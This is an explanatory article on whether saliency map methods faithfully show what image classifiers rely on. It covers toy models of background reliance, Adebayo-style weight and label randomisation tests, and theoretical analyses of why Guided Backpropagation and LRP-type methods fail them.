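# Testing whether saliency maps are valid and whether image models rely on backgrounds

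## What a saliency map claims and how background evidence can mislead

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it supposedly mattered to a model's output. The scores are usually shown as a heatmap over the image, with warm colours marking the highest ones. Developers use these maps to debug image classifiers, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggested that a doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led to a result. People often use them to check whether a classifier recognises an object or only its usual surroundings. This works only if the map correctly shows what the model relied on, which is surprisingly hard to verify.

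### From an image to a score

An image classifier is a program that takes an image, stored as a grid of numbers, and computes a number called the class score for each label it can give. Its answer is the label with the highest score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

Many saliency methods start from the raw score for a class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave a reason for using it when they generated typical images of a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. The probability of "goose" can rise just because the score for "duck" has fallen, but the raw score for "goose" does not depend on the scores for other classes.

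Most classifiers of this kind are neural networks, whose scores depend on so many learned weights that nobody can tell from them which pixels mattered. The problem also has no unique solution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there is one prediction to explain and as many unknown importance scores as there are input features, so infinitely many maps would fit. Every method therefore makes its own assumption about what "importance" means.

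### The main methods

Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to a given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the class score and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. The gradient map shows the size of these derivatives, so a high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. A related method, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, giving xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ.

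Both methods fail where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network of one input, S(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the score climbs from 0 to 1, but the whole climb happens before x reaches 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero and so is gradient times input, although x alone produced the score. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline image x′ to the actual image x:

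IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the score. The values always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. However, someone has to choose the baseline. For images they suggest a black one, but the formula then gives every black pixel a value of zero however the model uses it, so the map can't highlight the fully black parts of a crow's feathers.

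*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which modifies the usual gradient calculation. The usual calculation works backwards from the score to the pixels, layer by layer, and blocks the signal at each ReLU that was off for this image. Guided Backpropagation also blocks any negative signal at a ReLU. The resulting maps are sharper, but they no longer show the gradient of the model's score. Wang and colleagues note that the method cannot identify evidence against a class.

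*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju et al., 2016) computes its map at the last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels. In that layer, the network holds a stack of coarse grids, or channels, that respond to different patterns in the image. The method averages the gradient of the score over each grid Aₖ to get a weight wₖ, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive part, ReLU(Σ wₖAₖ). It then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. Because the grids are coarse, a highlighted patch at the edge of a bird also covers some of the background.

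Occlusion methods cover part of the image and run the model again. The score for part i is the drop in the model's output, S(x) − S(x without part i). The map can depend on the size of the cover. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) slid grey squares of several sizes over one photograph, and the map centred on the main subject only with the bigger squares. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, covers many parts at once. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them and records the model's output each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which patches were visible, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients make up the map.

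These methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ranking of the features. A photograph therefore has no single saliency map unless the method and its settings are specified.

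### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either one without the other. They regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to decide how much to trust a prediction about whether someone will reoffend.

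Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a bird beside a lake, and the saliency map highlights the bird. The model may be using the bird, or the method may highlight any object with a crisp outline, whatever the model uses. The second explanation is a real possibility, because Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, could still make out a bird in some maps after replacing much of a network's learned weights with random numbers. If the map highlights the lake instead, the model may have learned a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but is not the evidence the task is meant to test. Or the model may be using the bird, and the method may have made an error. In both cases, inspecting the map more closely won't show which explanation is correct.

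Researchers nevertheless judged these maps partly on plausibility from the start. Simonyan and colleagues expected high-gradient pixels to lie on the object, and they entered their maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects. They got 46.4% of the images wrong, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike their network, was trained on marked object locations. That is a respectable result for a network trained only on labels, and it is evidence that the maps find objects, but it doesn't establish that they find what the model used.

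The same confusion can make a good method look bad. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf under the insect. A test that rewards values inside a hand-drawn box around the butterfly would count the leaf as a mistake, even if the leaf had contributed to the network's answer. Ancona and colleagues complain more generally that people favour methods whose maps match their expectations over methods that may reflect the network's behaviour more closely.

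### Signal present, signal used, signal needed

Talk of a model "relying on the background" tends to merge three questions with different answers.

- Does the background carry information about the label? This is background signal, and it belongs to the photographs. Experiments in which networks classify objects from backgrounds alone establish that it exists, but they leave open what any other network does with it.
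- Does this model use that information? Background reliance is how far a given model's output changes because the background changes.
- Does this model need the background to be correct? A score can move a good deal without changing the answer.

Ribeiro and colleagues built a classifier for which all three answers are yes. They deliberately put the signal in the background by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. This showed, without a saliency map, that the classifier used the background. Ten test photographs included a husky on snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The classifier therefore needed snow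 to identify at least that wolf correctly.

They then showed 27 graduate students the ten predictions, first without LIME maps and later with them. Before seeing the maps, 12 students named snow as something the classifier might be using, and afterwards 25 did. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The experimenters knew the map was right in this case because they had deliberately trained a bad classifier. The students didn't know that, so a map that highlighted the snow by mistake would presumably have persuaded them just as well.

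### A model with two features

A simple example shows that the three questions can have different answers. Suppose a classifier separates water birds from land birds using two numbers. The foreground feature f is 1 if the bird has the body of a water bird and −1 if it has the body of a land bird. The background feature b is 1 for water and −1 for land. A positive score means "water bird". The dataset has 100 photographs, 50 of each kind of bird, and the background matches the bird in 45 of each 50. Someone who looked only at b would label 90 of the 100 correctly, so the background strongly predicts the label.

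| Model | Score | Correct out of 100 | Score, water bird on water | Score, same bird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2f | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2f + b | 100 | 3 | 1 |
| C | f + 2b | 90 | 3 | −1 |

Model A gives the background a weight of zero, even though the background predicts the label nine times in ten. Model B uses the background, since moving the bird from water to land lowers the score from 3 to 1, but its answer stays correct. Model C is wrong whenever the background does not match the bird.

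Accuracy does not distinguish A from B. If the background had matched the bird in all 100 photographs, C would also have scored 100, and its accuracy on them could not have revealed its reliance on the background. Whether a model needs the background also depends on what replaces it. With a neutral background (b = 0), C gives the water bird a score of 1 and classifies it correctly, but it gets the bird wrong when the background is misleading.

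Suppose model B receives a photograph in which a lake fills most of the frame, so f = 1 and b = 3. The score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. The gradient is 2 for the foreground and 1 for the background, so a gradient map ranks the bird first. Gradient times input is 2 for the foreground and 3 for the background, so that map ranks the lake first. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures how much the score would change per unit of each feature, while the product measures how much each feature added to this score compared with a value of zero.

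Ancona and colleagues make the point with money. If a model predicts future capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, the gradient favours the second investment by almost ten to one. For somebody who has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, and the order reverses. (The paper prints $1,000 for the last figure, but its own total of $115,000 requires $10,000.)

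The choice of baseline can also change the ranking. In a linear model, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero equals gradient times input, so the bird photograph again gets 2 for the bird and 3 for the background. If the baseline is a picture with just as much water, b′ = 3, the background's value becomes (3 − 3) × 1 = 0, and the lake disappears from the map even though the model hasn't changed. Even this toy case seems to support Sarpong and Commey's conclusion that an attribution has meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it.

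### Why a map needs an independent check

With models A, B and C, a reader can compare any map with the weights. No such check is available for a deep network, so a heatmap over a lake is hard to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished problems with the model from problems with the method or side effects of altering the image, so they turned to axioms such as completeness. Axioms rule out some bad methods, but completeness only determines what the values add up to, and Wang and colleagues caution that satisfying the usual axioms may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful.

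People usually want to know whether a model relies on the lake, meaning how its output would change if the lake were different. Sarpong and Commey stress that most attribution methods do not measure the effect of such an intervention, and that reading their values as causal effects requires extra assumptions, which authors rarely state.

The remedy is to change something deliberately and record the result. Experimenters can scramble the network's weights, or train it on shuffled labels, and see whether the map changes. They can plant a cue whose relation to the label they control, so that they know in advance what a faithful map should show. They can delete the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure how far the network's score falls. They can also measure background reliance directly, without using the map, by keeping the bird, replacing the lake and counting how many of the network's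 answers change. All of these checks rest on assumptions. For example, deleting pixels can produce images unlike those the network was trained on, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the score may fall for that reason alone.

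## Randomisation tests of saliency methods

Replacing a classifier's learned weights with random numbers leaves it unable to recognise anything. If a saliency method still produces the same map for the same photograph, the map does not depend on what the classifier had learned and so cannot explain it. Adebayo and colleagues based two tests on this reasoning. The parameter randomisation test compares maps made before and after the weights are randomised. The label randomisation test compares maps from a network trained on true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

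Every saliency method leaves its map unchanged under some changes to the model or the data. Adebayo and colleagues call these the method's invariances. Many are harmless, but a method is unsuitable if it is invariant to the difference the user wants to detect. In the bird example, model A ignores the background and model C relies mainly on it. If a method drew the same map for both, nobody could use the map to tell them apart, however convincing it looked.

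### Randomising the weights

In the parameter test, experimenters first compute a saliency map for an image using a trained network. They then replace some of the network's learned weights with random values, compute the map again for the same image and compare the two maps.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they started with the top layer, which produces the class scores, and worked down towards the pixels without restoring the layers they had already randomised. The class scores are meaningless after the first step, although the lower layers still hold everything they learned. After the last step, nothing learned remains. In the other version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others. This shows which layers a map depends on.

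Their largest network was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also used two smaller networks, one convolutional and one without convolutions, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). All the networks worked well before randomisation, and the two small ones classified 99.2% and 98.7% of the MNIST test digits correctly. They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

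### Training on shuffled labels

In the label test, the experimenters shuffle the labels of the training images, so a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7. They then train a network on the shuffled labels until its training accuracy exceeds 95%. Because the labels no longer relate to the images, the network can only memorise the label of each image, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The experimenters then compare its saliency maps with those of a normally trained network of the same design, using the same test images.

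Unlike the scrambled network in the parameter test, this network has learned something, but not the real relation between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation stays the same as with the real diagnoses, it does not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis. They ran this test only on the two sets of small pictures, so the results provide little direct evidence about photographs with complicated backgrounds.

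### Measuring whether a map has changed

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by eye and with four measures.

- The signed rank correlation (Spearman's) orders the pixels of each map from the lowest score to the highest and compares the two orders. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.
- The absolute rank correlation does the same after dropping the minus signs, so strong evidence against a class counts the same as strong evidence for it.
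- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two maps for brightness, contrast and structure.
- The HOG correlation divides each map into cells, records the directions in which edges run in each cell, and correlates the two records. HOG stands for histogram of oriented gradients.

They used the last two only on ImageNet photographs. To find the score that means "no similarity" on each scale, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero. They set no cut-off for how far a score has to fall before a map counts as changed, so the verdicts below involve some judgement.

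### What happened to each method

The gradient map changed substantially as the weights became random, and Adebayo and colleagues report that Grad-CAM's map changed too. They count both methods as passing.

Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed. Neither did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map to get finer detail. This held for every network and dataset tested, and it made almost no difference which layer the experimenters randomised. For a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the skeleton, the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a completely random network.

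Maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird, a junco, after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The maps also stayed similar to the originals by absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG correlation, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A developer who displays only the size of each score, without its sign, would therefore see little change.

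The choice of measure also matters for Grad-CAM. On the ImageNet photographs, its SSIM stayed high, close to the values for Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed, so it passed less clearly than the gradient did. The SSIM may have stayed high because Grad-CAM's maps are so smooth that even quite different ones match in most small windows.

Shuffling the labels produced a similar pattern. The gradient map changed substantially, as did its SmoothGrad version, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation changed visibly this time, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so its map would have looked plausible to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input again changed mainly in sign, and the digit was still clearly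 visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

### Why a random network can still outline the object

For gradient times input, much of the result comes from multiplying the gradient by the input. For example, an image of four pixels has two black background pixels with the value 0 and two object pixels with the value 1. The model is linear, so its gradient is its list of weights.

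| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 (object) | Pixel 4 (object) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained weights | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Random weights | −2 | 4 | −1 | −3 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Same, without signs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

With the random weights, both object pixels change from positive to negative, and the signed rank correlation between the two maps is −0.78. Without the signs, the correlation is +0.78 and the map still traces the object exactly. Over many draws of random weights, the signed correlation averages zero, because each set of weights is as likely as the same set with every sign reversed. But the correlation without signs can never fall below 0.78, because the black pixels always score zero and rank last. The gradient map has no such minimum, and its largest value moves from pixel 3, on the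 object, to pixel 2, in the background.

Photographs rarely have a perfectly black background, so Adebayo and colleagues tried the same thing on ImageNet images. They multiplied each image by two different sets of random numbers in place of a gradient and compared the products. The image dominated the result even when the random numbers changed drastically. They concluded that methods that multiply the gradient by the image could mostly be returning the input whenever the gradient looks like noise, which it often does. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also multiplies by the image and has the same weakness.

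This doesn't explain Guided Backpropagation, which doesn't multiply by the image. Here Adebayo and colleagues point to the convolutional design. They analysed a very small network that slides one filter, a 3 × 3 grid of weights, across a grey image. At each position it multiplies the nine pixels by the nine weights, adds up the products and passes the sum to a ReLU. The network's output is the total over all positions. The gradient for a pixel away from the border is then

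∂S/∂x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₉w₉,

where the w's are the filter's weights and each a is 1 if the ReLU at the corresponding neighbouring position is on and 0 if it is off. In an evenly coloured area all nine ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge some are on and some are off, and the gradient differs from its surroundings. The outline can therefore appear even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues say only that "perhaps" something similar happens when a network stacks many such layers.

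The experimenters also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier or training data. For three photographs, its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps for Inception v3. The closest matches came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, whose maps also changed least under randomisation. When the experimenters erased everything except the edges from a photograph, the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same as before.

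An edge detector often marks the features a person would use to identify a bird, such as the beak and the outline of the wing. With a saliency method that works like an edge detector, someone who expects the classifier to use the beak would see the beak highlighted even if the classifier used only the lake in the background.

### Object detectors

An object detector draws and labels a box around each object in an image, so a saliency map can explain either the label or the position of one side of the box. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to three detectors, Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0. It applied Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both to each detector, for a total of twelve combinations.

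After randomising all the weights, they judged the maps for 15 images by eye. A map gained points if it covered more than one object or if its texture or range of values had changed. It lost points if it looked like the output of an edge detector, highlighted only the object in the box or contained artefacts such as a checkerboard pattern. The highest possible score was 7. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5, and both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1.

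Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the ability to explain a detector depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. As they note, Guided Backpropagation differs from the ordinary gradient only in how it treats ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. Its score of 7 on that detector is therefore the gradient's score, and the gradient had already passed on classifiers. This can't explain why Integrated Gradients also did better on EfficientDet-D0 than on the other two detectors, so the detector still seems to have some effect.

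The evidence is fairly weak, though. A method needed only one favourable property to pass. Padmanabhan and colleagues write in their discussion that every method passes, but in the captions to their example maps they write that Faster R-CNN fails. The Guided Backpropagation maps for Faster R-CNN also developed a checkerboard pattern. Because of this pattern, the maps before and after randomisation scored as similar on SSIM, even though the pattern's centre had moved. Their more useful finding may be that sensitivity also varied between object classes, so a pass for "person" doesn't guarantee a pass for "dog".

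### Recent uses of the test

Two papers from 2026 use shortened forms of the parameter test to check other work. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) propose saliency methods that first split a trained ReLU network into two networks without negative weights. The difference between their outputs is the original score. SplitLRP then applies layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the layers and divides it among each unit's inputs according to their contributions. SplitCAM and SplitGrad use the gradients of the split network instead.

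They replaced the weights in the last three layers of VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, with random noise and measured how similar the maps remained to the originals. The table gives some of their results, with a range where they tried several settings. Guided Backpropagation builds on Deconvolution.

| Method | HOG correlation | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
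| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitLRP | 0.994–0.998 | 0.999–1.000 | 0.446–0.562 |
| SplitCAM | 0.724–0.804 | 0.096–0.729 | 0.148–0.319 |
| SplitGrad | 0.677–0.795 | 0.149–0.711 | 0.091–0.306 |

Zimmermann and Loho report that, by two of the three measures, the SplitLRP maps hardly changed when the layers that determine the label were randomised. They attribute this to the lack of negative weights, which makes the gradients in the split network so large that changes to the final layers barely affect the maps.

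The result matters because SplitLRP is good at finding objects. In one setting in the table, its highest-scoring pixel lay on the object in 87.1% of the test images, compared with 45.8% for a random map. In the same setting, the signed rank correlation after randomisation was 0.999. Someone who judged the method by how often it located the object would have rated it highly but learned almost nothing about whether its maps depended on the network's decision.

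Zimmermann and Loho also claim that SplitCAM and SplitGrad maps changed more than those of all the older methods they tested. Their results support this only when change is measured by SSIM. The gradient and Integrated Gradients maps both changed much more than the SplitCAM and SplitGrad maps by HOG correlation, and Integrated Gradients had a lower signed rank correlation than nearly every SplitCAM and SplitGrad setting. The measures even disagree about SplitLRP, since its maps changed more than those of Integrated Gradients by SSIM. A method reported to pass on a single measure may therefore have passed only because of the measure chosen.

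Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, used the test to study whether bigger networks have better explanations. They randomised ten randomly chosen layers in each network and measured the change as 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the maps before and after, so a map whose scores all switched sign would count as unchanged. In three runs of 32 pet photographs each, they found moderate to high changes for all five methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM.

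The maps for ResNet-101 changed more than those for the smaller ResNet-18 with every method except Grad-CAM. The maps for the larger DenseNet, from another family of networks, also changed more. For vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the result was mostly the opposite. These comparisons are hard to interpret because randomising ten layers alters more than half of an 18-layer network but only about a tenth of a 101-layer one.

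Cedro and Chlebus added a check that shuffles the image's pixels and leaves the network unchanged. Most of the gradient-based methods showed low sensitivity to this, which is a bad sign because a shuffled photograph no longer contains a recognisable pet. But passing this check wouldn't show that a map depends on the network, because shuffling the pixels would also change an edge detector's output.

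### What a fail and a pass license

A clear failure, like that of Guided Backpropagation, is a reason not to use a method for tasks that depend on what the network has learned, such as debugging it or checking whether it relies on the background. The map can still be meaningful, because even an untrained convolutional network responds to the structure of images. Other researchers have used such networks to remove noise from photographs or fill in missing parts. Adebayo and colleagues accept that users might still learn something about the network's design from a map that fails, and they present their tests as a step towards better evaluation, not as a verdict on existing methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute whether failing proves that a method is bad.

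The signed scores from Integrated Gradients depended on the network's weights, but the outline that most people would notice in its maps did not. A single verdict of valid or invalid would leave out this difference. A user could reasonably pay attention to whether a region counts for or against a class without treating the visible outline of a bird as evidence that the network used the bird.

Passing the parameter test shows that a map is sensitive to the network's weights, but not that the map is correct. A method that used the weights to seed a random number generator and output the noise as a map would pass, because any change to the weights would produce completely different noise. Reversing every sign in a gradient map would also leave its sensitivity intact, but the map would then show evidence for a class as evidence against it.

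Gupta and Arora (2019) devised an addition to existing saliency methods called competition for pixels. It computes a map for every possible label and uses a competition between the labels to remove less relevant pixels. This helps the methods pass both randomisation tests. It may well be an improvement, since a pixel that supports every label equally does little to explain why the network chose one of them. But passing the tests doesn't establish that the remaining pixels are the ones the network used.

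Cedro and Chlebus found a similar gap in practice. Starting from a network pretrained on other images made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but didn't consistently improve their agreement with the regions that people had marked as relevant. Such agreement measures a map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model.

The parameter test also makes an easy comparison. A trained network and a scrambled one differ in almost everything, so a saliency method can pass by responding to any of those differences. A user worried about backgrounds has to distinguish between two working networks, one that recognises the bird and one that recognises the lake. The parameter test doesn't make that comparison, though Adebayo later came closer to it with models trained to use cues hidden from the user.

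## Proofs and re-analyses that dispute the randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed when a network's weights were randomised, but they could only guess why. Two theoretical papers offer an explanation that counts against the method. Other researchers have criticised the test, arguing that its results depend on how experimenters display the maps and measure their similarity, and on what task the network learned. Such an objection might show that a method should not have failed, or only that the test can't determine which of two methods is better.

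### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) analyses a small convolutional network whose weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. The network slides many filters across the image and passes each result through a ReLU. A class score is the sum of these outputs, weighted by a second set of random weights.

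Consider one patch of the image, y, and one filter, w. The ReLU is on if w·y, the sum of the products of their values, is positive. In that case the backward calculation adds a copy of the filter to the map at the patch's position, multiplied by the weight v that connects this ReLU to the class score. With N filters, the patch's part of the map is approximately

N × (average of h(v)) × (average of w, counted as zero where the ReLU is off),

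where h(v) is v for the ordinary gradient and max(v, 0) for Guided Backpropagation.

The second average is a scaled copy of the patch. Suppose the patch has two pixels, y = (1, 0). The ReLU is on exactly when the filter's first weight is positive. Among the filters that turn the ReLU on, the second weight is negative as often as positive, so it averages zero. The average filter is therefore a multiple of (1, 0). The same holds for any other patch, because random filters of this kind are equally likely to point in any direction.

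The first average determines whether this copy reaches the map. In the ordinary gradient, v is negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative signals, so the copies add up. The map is approximately the image once every patch is back in its place, whichever class the user asked about.

The number of filters the approximation needs grows with the size of the filter. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand 3 × 3 colour filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Fewer seem to be enough in practice. With 256 larger filters and a photograph of a tabby cat, Guided Backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the gradient produced noise. Guided Backpropagation also produced noise in a network where every hidden unit is connected to the whole image. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a shrunken image, this kind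 of network couldn't match a convolutional network with 64 filters. This supports Adebayo and colleagues' suspicion that the convolutional design was responsible.

The proof covers only random weights. For trained networks, Nie and colleagues give a looser argument, based partly on measurements of VGG16. Its convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges. The units of its first fully connected layer all pass back almost the same picture, so the resulting map hardly depends on how the final layers weight those units for a given class. To check this, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map barely changed.

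They also randomised parts of VGG16 separately. In a completely random network, the Guided Backpropagation map reproduced every fine detail of the photograph. In the trained network, the map left out much of the background, and it still did when they randomised only the fully connected layers. The map therefore depends on training, since it shows which patches get through the convolutional layers, but it doesn't show how the last layers use those patches to choose a label.

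### How other methods lose the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, studied a larger group of methods that replace the gradient with their own rules for passing relevance backwards. Several use what is known as the z⁺ rule. It divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions, so input i receives from unit j the share

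max(0, wᵢⱼhᵢ) / Σₖ max(0, wₖⱼhₖ),

where hᵢ is the activation of input i and wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j. The shares for one layer form a matrix without negative entries. To get the map for a class, the method starts with the class score and multiplies it by one such matrix after another.

Multiplying many matrices of this kind destroys information. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes three quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one quarter to the other. The table shows the relevance for two classes at each layer, from the top down.

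| Layers passed | Starting from "water bird" | Starting from "land bird" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 2 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.625) |
| 5 | (0.516, 0.484) | (0.484, 0.516) |
| 10 | (0.5005, 0.4995) | (0.4995, 0.5005) |

After ten layers, the two classes have nearly the same map. Each layer averages the shares a little more, and without negative numbers, later layers can't restore the difference between them.

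Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that if the non-negative matrices in an infinite sequence approach a limit, their product converges to a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The proof excludes limits in which a column is zero or two columns are orthogonal. A real network has a finite number of layers, so the influence of the later ones shrinks but may not disappear. It shrinks more slowly in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones.

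The theorem applies directly to Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and the version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that uses the z⁺ rule. For PatternAttribution, Sixt and colleagues have measurements but no proof. Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason, because its extra ReLU makes the backward calculation non-linear, and here they cite the analysis by Nie and colleagues. DeepLIFT, which compares the image with a reference image, avoids the problem because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When they removed this feature, DeepLIFT converged as well. The problem doesn't affect the gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion or LIME.

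Their experiments also leave the trained network intact. On 200 images, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. The converging methods produced almost identical maps, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically indistinguishable.

Neither my two-unit example nor these photographs involve a scrambled network, so this evidence is harder to dismiss than the parameter randomisation test. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), Gupta and Arora called for subtler checks that disrupt the network less, and this evidence comes close to meeting that request.

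Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the code that Adebayo and colleagues had used, which kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomised. The original results therefore understated how much these maps depend on the early layers, which fits the finding that the convolutional layers of VGG16 do affect them. The criticism of these methods still stands, because Sixt and colleagues still found Guided Backpropagation insensitive to the later layers.

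A method can pass the test and still have the same weakness. Some versions of LRP use a different rule in the final layers, and their maps for VGG16 change when the weights are randomised. But the change mostly made whole areas stronger or weaker and left the details within them unchanged.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets these maps more favourably. It argues that they represent the input information used in a decision, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for each input. It adds that such methods have helped to detect spurious correlations, and criticises the earlier theories for describing known behaviour without predicting anything new. Even on this interpretation, a highlighted lake would show only that the model used information about the lake, not how much that information counted towards "water bird".

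### Signs, black pixels and the image multiplier

Adebayo and colleagues first reported their findings in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about*, defending Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent. They argued that the method appeared insensitive because the analysis dropped the signs of the scores and included pixels that always score zero.

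Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and their zero values inflate the rank correlation. If two lists of random positive numbers are set to zero in the same half of their positions, their rank correlation is more than 0.8.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation without signs fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer. It went no lower because both maps are still multiplied by the same image. Multiplying one image by two unrelated random vectors gives an average correlation of 0.424, so unrelated networks should give a value near 0.4. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

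They also objected to how the maps were drawn. Scaling each map to its own lowest and highest values hides how large the scores are. For example, the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores approached zero as the network became random, but the rescaled maps don't show this.

Sundararajan and Taly's reply refutes the claim that Integrated Gradients ignores the network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues say their later paper addresses the reply by reporting signed correlations alongside unsigned ones. The reply doesn't answer the criticism of the unsigned heatmap, where the object's outline remains visible. Sundararajan and Taly tested one method on MNIST, don't claim to have shown that it is trustworthy, and agree that researchers need to study how people read the maps.

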